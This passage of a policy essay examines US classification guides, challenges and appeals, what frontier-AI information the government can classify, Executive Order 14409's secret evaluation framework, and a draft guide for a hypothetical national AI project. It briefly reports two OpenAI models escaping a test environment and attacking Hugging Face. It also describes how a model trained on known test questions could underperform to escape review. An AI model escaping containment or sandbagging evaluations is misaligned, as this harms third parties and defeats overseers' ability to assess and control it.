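The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's experience suggests that rapid technological change alone need not make a guide unworkable. Its staff can propose a change to any row through the same online tool they use to search the guide. A working group drawn from all the agency's mission areas takes the proposal to the responsible official, and the agency publishes the decision as soon as that official approves it. It also issues a new edition of the whole guide about every six months. The agency says a change takes weeks or months instead of years. However,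 all the officials involved work for one agency. An AI guide for the whole department would need agreement among services that may want different answers, so the number of services involved may be a bigger obstacle than the pace of the technology.

Officials in slower organisations can use several remedies without a new rule. They can set an early date or event for ending classification when they can foresee how a fact will lose its sensitivity, as with Lantern's bird-like flight patterns. They can issue an interim memorandum when a new fact can't wait for the next edition.

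The manual also recommends that an official with many guides review 20 percent of them each year. This spreads out the work and makes a rushed review in the fifth year less likely, but each guide still goes five years between reviews. An official with ten guides could do better by reviewing the two that cover the fastest-moving technology every year and spreading reviews of the other eight over the five years.

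These remedies all depend on somebody noticing that the facts have changed. The drafter can use the remarks column to tell people what to watch for. The remark for Lantern's rain filter might be "Review at once if an open publication describes a filter that separates drones from birds in heavy rain." It is better for such a publication to prompt a review than to end the secrecy automatically, because two engineers could easily disagree about whether the published filter is the same as Lantern's.

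## Challenging a guide's decisions

A wrong entry in a guide can stand for five years before the next scheduled review, but people who work with the information can question it at any time. Under Section 1.8 of the Obama administration's order, anyone with authorised access who believes in good faith that a fact has the wrong classification is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. They can argue that the fact should be unclassified, that its level is too high, or that an unclassified fact should be classified.

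Suppose the army official answers the Lantern engineer's question about snow by adding a row to the guide in January 2027. The row classifies the fact that Lantern detects small drones better over snow as Secret for ten years. The official believes an enemy who knew this would wait to attack until the ground was bare. The engineer thinks the row is a mistake, because a published paper explains why any radar of this type should do better over snow.

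### From a phone call to an appeal

She can start by phoning the contact named in the guide. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages informal questions, partly to hold down the number of formal challenges. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can write to an official with original classification authority over the information, possibly the person who signed the row.

A formal challenge has to be in writing, but it can simply ask why the fact is classified, or why it is classified at that level. The official must then defend the decision, and the engineer doesn't have to prove that disclosure would be harmless. In agencies without the Defense Department's rule on damage statements, the official's defense may be the first written account of the damage expected from disclosure.

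Here is how her challenge might go.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The army receives her written challenge. |
| 2 April 2027 | The 60 days for an initial response run out. The army writes that it needs longer and promises an answer by 14 May. |
| 14 May 2027 | The army rejects the challenge and tells her how she can appeal. |
| 1 June 2027 | The army receives her internal appeal. |
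| 30 August 2027 | The 90 days for answering the appeal run out, and she has heard nothing. |
| 31 August 2027 | She forwards the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). |

If the army had never answered the original challenge, she could have taken it to ISCAP after 120 days, on 1 June. The order sets no deadline for the panel's decision.

The fact about snow stays Secret while the challenge is pending. This is sensible, because the army couldn't make the fact secret again if she published it and then lost the challenge. But an agency that wants to keep a secret therefore loses nothing by answering slowly.

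ISCAP has six senior members. Three come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, and the others represent the National Security Advisor, the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel discusses CIA information. If the panel sides with the engineer, the head of the agency whose decision was challenged can still appeal to the President, and the fact stays classified until the President decides.

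A failed challenge can block later ones. An agency doesn't have to process a challenge if somebody else has challenged the same information within the past two years, or if the information is the subject of a pending lawsuit. ISCAP won't hear an appeal about information that it or a federal court has reviewed in the past two years. If the engineer argues her case badly in 2027, a colleague with better evidence may have to wait until 2029.

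The order also requires agencies to protect challengers from retribution and to let them seek review by an impartial official or panel. Agencies must log formal challenges and process them separately from Freedom of Information Act requests, whose queue can be very long. The procedure doesn't cover manuscripts that people must submit for review before publication, such as a retired general's memoir.

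### How many challenges succeed

The latest government-wide figures on formal challenges are for fiscal year 2017. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that the next year's report omitted the count, along with several other statistics. The 2016 and 2017 figures below come from ISOO's *Report to the President* for each year.

| Fiscal year | Formal challenges | Classification upheld | Overturned in whole or in part | Neither |
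|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 954 | 684 (72%) | 167 (17.5%) | 103 still open |
| 2017 | 721 | 638 (88%) | 58 (8%) | 25 closed for administrative reasons |

More than 40 percent of challenges succeeded in 2015, when there were about as many as in 2016, according to FAS (2017). The success rate fell by about four-fifths over those two years. Agencies may have become more stubborn, or challengers may have run out of obvious mistakes to report. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since a few offices file most of the challenges and one large batch can shift the rate for the whole government.

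In 2016 a single military headquarters, U.S. Pacific Command, filed 496 of the 954 challenges, while the entire Justice Department filed one. In 2017 the Defense Department accounted for 677 of the 721 challenges, but only 40 came from the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. The CIA, the NSA and four other large intelligence agencies reported three in total. ISOO took Pacific Command's numbers as a sign of a strong challenge program. They at least show that a large organisation can file hundreds of challenges a year and keep functioning, so it isn't inevitable that other agencies file so few.

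Agencies reported about 49.5 million classification decisions in 2017, and there was roughly one formal challenge for every 69,000 of them. This ratio somewhat understates the reach of challenges, because nearly all of the decisions were derivative, meaning they repeated earlier ones, and a successful challenge to one row of a guide can correct thousands of documents. Compared with the 58,501 original decisions alone, there was one challenge for every 81. But if only 1 percent of the derivative decisions were wrong, people made almost half a million errors that year, while the formal procedure led to 58 corrections. The audits of Pentagon documents found error rates well above 1 percent.

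Very few challengers go on to appeal. ISCAP received one challenge appeal in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the NSA, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark the information in finer portions. Finer marking is still useful because it shows readers which parts they can share more widely.

### Why people seldom challenge

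Only people who already have access can challenge a classification, and they have the least to gain from changing it. The engineer can already read the fact about snow. The people who would benefit from its release, such as an airport planner or a university radar researcher, don't know there is anything to challenge.

She would also be arguing with the program that pays her employer. The ban on retribution might protect her from dismissal, but it would do little to stop the program office from quietly preferring a less troublesome engineer for the next contract. Even if she wins, she gets no reward for spending months on letters that weren't part of her job.

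An analyst who copies a Secret marking from an old report may have trouble forming an objection to it. If the analyst has never seen the guide behind the marking, they can't tell whether the report's writer misread an entry or the entry itself is wrong. The rule helps a little because a challenge can be just a question. But the analyst has to know that the procedure exists, and most of the Pentagon staff who answered the Inspector General's questions in 2013 had no training in it. In both 2016 and 2017, about a quarter of agencies had no formal challenge procedure, although the order requires one.

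Officials can reply that formal challenges are rare because informal questions settle most disagreements. This is plausible, since most people would rather make a phone call than start a case against a senior official, and a good answer often ends the matter. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, one of the six agencies that together reported three challenges, has a fast process for staff requests to change rows of its guide, so staff who can use it have little need for a formal challenge.

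But there is hardly any evidence about the rest of the government. ISOO's reports count only formal challenges, and a low count could mean that people resolve their doubts over the phone or that they keep quiet. The Inspector General's finding that people with conflicting guidance mostly chose the higher level suggests that many keep quiet. An agency could find out with little effort by having each guide's contact log the questions received and whether the answer changed anything. The official could also use the log to see which rows confuse people.

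In its report on fiscal year 2017, ISOO recommended that agencies cover the challenge procedure in training and performance evaluations, and said that users needed incentives. The Knight First Amendment Institute article of September 2026 proposes cash awards for staff whose good-faith challenges succeed. Paying only for successes would discourage frivolous challenges, but it would not reward someone whose reasonable challenge is rejected for good reason. FAS (2018) thought the procedure could do far more to reduce overclassification if agencies other than the few heavy users adopted it.

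### Requests from outside

An outsider can't challenge a row in a guide, but can ask an agency to review a particular document for release, a process called mandatory declassification review. The requester must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. The agency must then release whatever no longer meets the standards for classification, unless another law allows it to withhold the information.

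Suppose a reporter asks for the army's June 2026 report on testing Lantern in the rain. The army would have to review it portion by portion, and might release the statement that rain shortens the range but keep the 8.4-kilometre figure secret. If the army refuses the request, the reporter can appeal within the army and then to ISCAP. If the army gives no final answer within a year, the reporter can go straight to ISCAP.

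The procedure excludes the papers of the sitting President and White House staff, certain operational files of the intelligence agencies, and anything involved in a pending lawsuit. Intelligence agencies can also refuse requests from anyone other than an individual American citizen or permanent resident. The CIA can therefore turn away a request from a newspaper, though an American reporter at the paper can file one.

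Outsiders do much better with these requests than insiders do with challenges. The table gives ISOO's figures for 2017.

| Route | Who decides | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Formal challenge by an insider | The agency | 8% |
| Request for declassification review | The agency | 91% |
| Appeal of a refused request | The agency | 83% |
| Further appeal | ISCAP | 93% of documents |

The percentages for requests and agency appeals are rough, because some agencies counted pages and others counted documents. The comparison is also weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a challenge usually concerns a fact that officials in a current program want to protect, whereas many review requests concern old documents, which an agency can release without implying that it was wrong to classify them. An agency can also grant a review request in part by releasing a few harmless paragraphs.

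The main problem for requesters is delay. In 2016 agencies took an average of 260 days to resolve a request and 472 days to resolve an appeal. By the end of fiscal year 2017, 20,556 requests had waited for more than a year, about 50 percent more than the year before. Almost all were at the National Archives and its presidential libraries, which usually have to consult other agencies before releasing anything.

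### ISCAP's record

The panel has often overruled agencies. It declassified 29 percent of the first 2,407 documents it acted on in full and another 46 percent in part, according to the National Archives. By 2017 it had acted on 2,935 documents and declassified more than 75 percent of them in full or in part. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided appeals covering 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part.

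People appeal over documents they have some reason to think are releasable, so these results don't show that three-quarters of all secrets are unnecessary. But agencies had refused or failed to release each of these documents, and the officials who overruled them came from the departments that create most of the government's secrets. If such a panel so often finds more to release, agencies are probably withholding a good deal they couldn't defend to their peers.

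ISCAP decides so few cases that most agencies can ignore the risk of losing one. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace, the panel would need more than 20 years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. On 31 August 2026, ISOO announced the release of 38 documents from the files of an aide to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. The appeal for them was numbered 2008-026, which suggests that it had been pending for 18 years.

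ISOO has partly blamed a handful of prolific requesters, one of whom filed 450 of the 577 appeals to ISCAP in 2017. It proposed adding a member of the public to the panel and changing the rules so that the panel could concentrate on historically important records. But 76 percent of the 2017 appeals reached the panel because an agency had missed the one-year deadline for answering a request.

The panel's final decisions can affect more than the documents at issue, because the order requires agencies to consider them in later declassification reviews. If ISCAP released Lantern's range from one report, the official would also need to change the row in the guide, or engineers would keep marking a publicly known number Secret.

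### Going to court

The reporter could instead request the test report under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the army refused. Since 1974 the Act has allowed judges to inspect classified documents in private and decide for themselves whether the agency classified them properly. But judges give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of the harm that release would cause. If the explanation is plausible and reasonably specific, and nothing suggests bad faith, the agency usually wins.

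Judges have good reason to be cautious about overruling a classification decision, since a judge who sees one army test report can't easily tell what an enemy could combine it with. But a reporter seeking the report has to dispute the claimed harm without having read the document, and the court tends to side with the army, which has. The army can use the guide's damage statement as a first draft of its explanation to the court.

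The order also lets agencies classify information after somebody has asked for it, provided that a senior official takes part and considers each document individually. Agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if its existence is classified. The NSA could give that answer to anyone who requested any plan it had for a code-breaking quantum computer, whether or not such a plan existed.

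Lawsuits can still speed up a release, because an agency has to answer to a judge, but they also take staff away from other work. ISOO blamed the demands of such litigation for a fall in the share of pages that agencies declassified in their systematic reviews of older records, from 79 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2017. A reporter's lawsuit over one document may therefore delay the release of another that a historian is waiting for.

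### Complaining to ISOO

People inside or outside the government can also complain to the director of ISOO, even if they don't have access to the information. The director must consider the complaint and act on it. If the director finds that an agency classified information in violation of the order, he or she can require the agency to declassify it, subject to an appeal to the President. Outsiders can't directly invoke any power this strong.

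The director has much less power over the people responsible. The director reports violations to the head of the agency or its senior classification official, and the agency then chooses the penalty. The order allows sanctions for needless classification only if the person acted knowingly, wilfully or negligently. An official who approved a faulty guide entry after an honest mistake may therefore have broken no rule. If the official was negligent, the penalty is decided by the same agency that wanted the information kept secret.

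## Which AI facts the United States government can classify

The army bought Lantern, so nearly everything its engineers write about the radar is produced for the government. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is different because private companies build it, mostly with their own money. An official may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it. The drafter of an AI guide therefore has to check whether a fact meets this condition before asking what harm its disclosure would do.

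### Four cases

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model called Juniper. Juniper's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Information | Link to the government | Can an official classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper's weights | None | No |
| A model that Alder builds under an army contract | Produced for the government | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
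| Results of a government test on Juniper | Produced by the government | Yes, if they meet the other conditions |
| A university's published paper on a method that Juniper uses | None, unless the government paid for it | No |

The first answer holds even if a government laboratory has a copy of the weights for testing. The executive order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and Alder originated the weights. If the laboratory has promised to keep them confidential, it is keeping a company's secret, not a state secret. The answer changes if Alder trains a copy of Juniper on classified intelligence reports. Someone might be able to extract the reports from that copy, so it needs at least the same protection as the reports. The original remains an ordinary commercial product.

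If the army paid Alder to build a model from scratch, an official could classify any part of it that met the legal conditions. Agencies more often adapt something that already exists, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, directs them to. The army's contract would then cover only the adaptation, such as recordings of drone engines and the retrained weights. But halfway through the contract, Alder's staff might discover a training trick that would improve every model the company sells. Because the army paid for the work, an official could classify the trick, and Alder would have a good reason to keep its best researchers off government projects.

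The government owns the results of its tests, so if the NSA finds that Juniper can break into a certain kind of factory controller, it can classify the finding. Alder can still run its own test and publish the results. But once the NSA has briefed a cleared Alder employee, the company will struggle to prove that a later publication didn't come from the briefing. A sensible guide would require officials to record what the company already knows before briefing it.

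An agency can also keep results from the public without classifying them. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of frontier models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). CAISI had published more than 40 of them. It still tests models and now sends the results to other parts of the government, according to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026). An order not to publish doesn't classify a result, so nobody needs a clearance to read it and it has no declassification date.

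The government cannot classify a published AI paper, because it doesn't own the paper and nobody can take it back. But an official can classify the government's connection to the paper. For example, a classification guide might include the fact that a secret program relies on the paper's method, or that government testers found a flaw in that method.

### Research that the government pays for

The fourth case is more complicated if a federal grant paid for the paper, because an official might argue that the university produced it for the government. President Reagan settled how agencies should handle this in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), after defense officials had tried for several years to limit what universities shared with visitors from the Soviet bloc.

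The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control over such research, the funding agency must classify it. The agency should decide whether to classify research before it awards the grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it. The George W. Bush administration confirmed the policy in November 2001.

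A grant for research on training methods is either open or classified, and a professor who doesn't want to give up publishing can turn down a classified one. An agency can't award an open grant and later ask the professor to keep the results quiet because they turned out to be "sensitive". To keep them secret, it has to get an official to classify them and be able to defend the decision.

The directive covers little frontier AI work, though, because it excludes proprietary research and industrial development, which make up most of the work at the leading companies. It is also only a presidential policy, so a later President can withdraw it without asking Congress.

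### Contracts, patents and export controls

The government has several ways to restrict information that it can't classify. The simplest is a contract. Alder could agree to let the army review its papers before publication, or to keep the design of a data center confidential, in return for money or computing power. The obligation binds only Alder, and the usual penalty for breaking it is a lawsuit or the loss of the contract. That can be enough to deter a company with large government sales. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies don't concern secrecy, but matters such as a supplier's power to switch off a model that soldiers depend on. An agency could still threaten to end a contract in order to get a secrecy clause.

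Patent law lets the government impose secrecy even on inventions it had no part in. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must show defense agencies any application whose disclosure might harm national security. If an agency objects, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who violates it can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

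Secrecy orders are poorly suited to AI because they apply only to people who seek patents. AI companies tend to protect their best training methods as trade secrets, and nobody can patent pure mathematics. Researchers who immediately post their results online also give the patent office nothing to review.

Export controls are the strongest of these tools. The Commerce Department can restrict sending a technology abroad or showing it to foreign nationals in the United States, whoever owns it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. On 12 June 2026 the department gave the AI company Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. This account comes from Protect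 Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing for records about the government's AI policy. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

That episode shows how much the government can do to a private model without classifying anything. But export controls limit foreigners' access to technology and don't keep facts from the public. Alder's American staff could still read controlled weights without clearances, and the rules mostly exempt already published information.

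Officials can also ask companies to limit their research, as they did with the centrifuge companies in the 1960s. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that in December 2026 the NSA would not say whether it had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. Such a request needs no legal authority and adds no entry to a classification guide that anyone could challenge.

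### A secrecy law for AI

Congress could close most of these gaps with a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The law might make certain information about advanced AI secret from the moment anyone discovered it until an official released it.

The main argument for such a law is that the most dangerous discovery will probably happen in a company. Suppose a researcher at Alder finds a cheap way to train a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon. No official could classify the method, and Alder would be free to publish it. Its managers might well keep it secret for commercial reasons, but they might change their minds if a rival published something similar. A law would also treat competitors alike, so a cautious company wouldn't lose staff or reputation to one that published freely.

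The first problem is defining which AI facts are secret, because hospitals, banks and weapon designers all use much the same methods. Few civilians, by comparison, need to know how to design a warhead. A definition as broad as the nuclear one would cover textbooks and a great deal of free software. The government would then have to spend decades releasing harmless facts, as it did with nuclear science, while researchers abroad went on publishing. The task would also be larger because far more people work in AI.

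A court might also find the law unconstitutional. The *Progressive* case left open whether the government can stop someone from publishing a secret worked out without access to classified material. A federal appeals court later held, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find out when something has gone wrong. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. Under a broad secrecy law, Hugging Face might have needed permission to publish its findings.

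The case for a narrow law is better. It could require a cabinet secretary to designate a particular kind of information in writing and announce that the designation exists, as the Energy Department must for private nuclear inventions. It could also provide compensation, as the patent law does, and have each designation expire after perhaps two years unless the secretary renewed it. Such a law would cover the cheap weapon-making method but not textbooks, although it would still depend on someone at Alder recognising the danger and telling the government. A current proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead move toward disclosure by imposing transparency requirements and independent audits, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

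### Executive Order 14409

Some information about AI is already classified. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking and sets the threshold at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could ask whether a model is covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it before everyone else.

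| Item | Status in the order or memorandum | Public position since |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified | Unpublished |
| Threshold for a covered model | Unclear | Reportedly classified |
| Framework for access before release | Not described as classified | Withheld, partly on national security grounds |
| Names of trusted partners | Not described as classified | Withheld, partly on national security grounds |
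| Annex to the June memorandum on AI | Classified | Due by 3 September 2026 |

The word "classified" comes before "benchmarking process", so it is unclear whether the threshold that the process produces is also classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified, while Protect Democracy argues that only the benchmarking method is. A classification guide with separate rows for the test questions, the scores of particular models and the threshold would have settled the question.

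The government has good reason to hide the test questions. A company that knew them could train its model to do badly and escape review, and the questions might reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about. Hiding the threshold is harder to defend, because developers need some idea of it to plan. The NSA's hidden qubit thresholds caused the same problem. The new system is better in that a company can ask about its own model, and officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". But the company can ask only once it has a model to show, perhaps after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

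De Mooy thinks the government could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests classified. Export rules have long worked this way, with public limits on measures such as the length of encryption keys. For AI, the obvious measure to publish is the amount of computing used in training. De Mooy would use it only as a first screen, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and later training can change what a model can do without exceeding the threshold.

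### A framework that may or may not be classified

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but the White House did not publish it. Asked about the secrecy, the official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

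People briefed at those meetings described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, though Mitchell reports that officials told companies they might add them later. During the 30 days, covered models are supposed to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

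Protect Democracy asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first release, from the White House science office, was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 more records, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

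The October letter changed the government's position. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its accompanying index. They list a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which the government withheld under three exemptions. One exemption covers national security and applies only to properly classified information. In August an official had talked about the framework as though it were unclassified. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, or perhaps somebody classified the framework after the request arrived, which the rules allow.

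The letter's wording doesn't settle the level either. Its warning of "grave damage to national security" matches none of the three legal standards, so a derivative classifier who had to quote from the framework couldn't tell from that phrase whether to write Secret or Top Secret.

The other 28 records that the government withheld on national security grounds are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners. The government says it withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. That reason raises the question of who owns the information. An official may be able to classify the government's choice of partners, since the government made that choice, but the customer lists belong to the companies, and Alder could publish its own list on its website.

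A court may never rule on the framework's classification, because the government also cites a cybersecurity law and the protection for internal deliberations, and a judge could keep the framework secret on either ground. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, argues that a final agency decision is a "textbook" public record.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

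Mitchell reports that officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and by saying that the document is still evolving. The second reason is weak, because the Lantern guide will change too, as will nearly every regulation. A government can publish a dated version of rules it expects to revise.

The first reason is stronger, at least for some lines. Rules on where the government stores unreleased models could help a thief, and a foreign intelligence service would learn whom to attack from a list of partners with early access to a powerful hacking tool. But neither reason applies to the length of the review, the grounds for extending it, or how a company can dispute a decision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified, told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". Critics on the left, such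 as Representative Lori Trahan, have said much the same.

Secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of it. A start-up can't design its product to pass a review whose terms it has never seen. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to models by August, but there were no published criteria for joining them.

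The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a company could in theory ignore it, but few are likely to after the June directive to Anthropic. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, the usual argument for publishing rules that people have to obey applies, and the government should publish the procedure but classify the tests.

### Existing guidance on AI secrets

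The unclassified text of the June memorandum, NSPM-11, doesn't instruct anyone to write an AI classification guide, though its classified annex might. The memorandum also required the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels" by early October, without explaining how to choose the level.

It also required the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the intelligence director to start exchanging data and models across their separate secure networks by the same deadline. That will be hard without shared guidance. If the army treats a model's error rate as Secret and the Energy Department treats it as unclassified, the staff who run the exchange will have to resolve the difference file by file.

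The ISOO notice of March 2026 doesn't address which facts about AI systems are secret. If Pentagon programs have followed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's advice to add AI facts to their own guides, those entries are scattered across documents that outsiders mostly can't see. The NSA should also have a guide that covers its benchmarks.

### Proposals for a national AI project

All these limits would matter less if the government built frontier AI itself, but as of 2026 private companies still build the leading models. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The commission wanted Congress to fund the program through long contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to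 give their suppliers the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the commission did not discuss what would be secret. Much of the work would still be eligible for classification, because the companies would be producing it for the government under contract.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats secrecy as a central concern. It predicts that the government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably as a joint venture with the companies, and that the core researchers will move into a secure facility. Aschenbrenner argues for protecting both the model weights and the "algorithmic secrets" that make training more efficient. He considers protecting the secrets more urgent because a rival could use them to build the next model, whereas today's weights will soon be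 obsolete.

The essay covers clearances, vetting and isolated computers in much more detail than which methods would be secret, so it could only be a starting point for a classification guide. The joint venture would also complicate the legal position, because methods the companies had invented before joining would still be theirs unless they sold them to the government or agreed by contract to protect them.

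The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the only one of the three that exists. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. It joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which researchers can use AI for problems in energy, physics and other sciences. Despite that comparison, it isn't a program to build artificial general intelligence. The order creates no new category of secret. It requires the platform to follow the applicable classification rules, and outside partners to follow both those rules and export controls. Since June 2026, NSPM-11 has also directed the department to use the mission to develop AI for national security work with private and other partners. That work will probably produce more facts to classify. Some will concern nuclear weapons and already be Restricted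 Data, whether a person or a model works them out.

### The claim about AI mathematics

In a December 2024 podcast interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, the technology investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had discouraged the funding of AI start-ups in meetings that spring. By his account, he objected that the government couldn't restrict AI because it was mathematics taught everywhere, and the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

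Andreessen didn't name the officials, so his story is hard to check. But in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency publicly advised against restricting open model weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks instead. That advice is better evidence of what the government planned to do, though an official may still have made a careless or threatening remark in a private meeting.

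Officials couldn't have carried out the threat by themselves, because the secrecy of nuclear physics rested on a statute and no similar statute covers mathematics. Under an executive order on classification, officials can classify mathematics that government staff or contractors produce, as the NSA has long done with codes, but not a theorem that a professor or a company proves independently.

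## A draft guide for a national AI project

Suppose Congress funds a project called Cedar, in which several companies build frontier AI under government contracts. An official could classify work done under those contracts, but not methods the companies brought with them and still own.

The guide below is the author's own draft, not a government document. It takes effect on 1 March 2027. Most of its classification periods start on the day Cedar's staff first record a fact. The project keeps a register of those days, so a 2027 report and a 2028 report on the same method lose their classification at the same time.

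| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify | What people may say openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's existence, purpose, budget and member organisations | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| Data center locations, total computing power, and the yearly share of it spent on safety research | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| Weights of a Cedar model, or enough of them to rebuild it | Top Secret | 1.4(g) | 5 years after training ends | The model's name, purpose and rough size |
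| Unpublished architecture or training method that at least halves the computing needed for a given result | Secret | 1.4(e) | 24 months | "Cedar uses published methods and some of its own." |
| Full list of the methods used in one training run, even if each is unclassified | Secret | 1.4(e) | 24 months | Any unclassified method, without saying which run used it |
| Amount of computing that a classified method saves | Secret | 1.4(e) | 24 months | Cedar's overall gain in efficiency over the past year, as a rounded figure |
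| Proportions in which Cedar mixes its training data | Secret | 1.4(e) | 24 months | The kinds of data, and how Cedar treats copyright and personal information |
| Scores of an unreleased model on general tests | Secret | 1.4(g) | 90 days after most staff can use the model | Scores of earlier models |
| Prompts, answers or procedures that would materially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Top Secret | 1.4(h) | 25 years | That a model can give such help, and what Cedar has done about it |
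| What happened in a safety failure, the harm it did, and Cedar's response | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| A working way to defeat a safeguard or monitor that Cedar still uses | Secret | 1.4(g) | When Cedar announces a replacement, or after 12 months, whichever comes first | That a weakness exists, and how serious it is |
| Methods for making models follow instructions, and for noticing when they don't | Unclassified | | | All of it |
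| An unrepaired weak point in the defences around the weights | Top Secret | 1.4(g) | When Cedar announces the repair, or after 24 months, whichever comes first | The security standard Cedar follows, and the date of the last outside test |
| A forecast of future capabilities that relies on unpublished Cedar results | Secret | 1.4(e) | 12 months | The range of years that Cedar's forecasters think likely |

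Each classified line would also need value and damage statements. For the weights, the damage statement might be "A thief could run the model the same day and strip out its safeguards." For a training method, it might be "A rival could build an equally capable model several months sooner." A full guide would have more lines, for instance on the software flaws that Cedar's models discover.

### What Cedar can't hide

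The NSA could hide whether it planned a code-breaking quantum computer, because a plan can be kept within a few offices. Cedar would be harder to hide because it would need thousands of staff and several enormous data centers, which satellites can photograph. The best argument for secrecy is that announcing the project may provoke a rival into starting its own. The Department of Defense manual tells officials to consider whether news of an achievement would "spur a foreign nation" to similar effort. But the race among American AI companies is already public, so the announcement would add little to what rivals know.

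Knowing Cedar's total computing power helps a rival estimate how large its next model could be, though anyone can get a rough figure for the total from a site's electricity supply. How Cedar divides its computing among experiments reveals more, because a sudden shift shows which idea is working. A full guide should classify that division as Secret.

Disclosing the yearly share spent on safety research is harmless by comparison, but outsiders have had trouble getting this figure from a company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, check how it split its computing between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A single percentage each year would not reveal any design to a rival, and it would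 let Congress see whether Cedar was spending what it had promised.

### Weights

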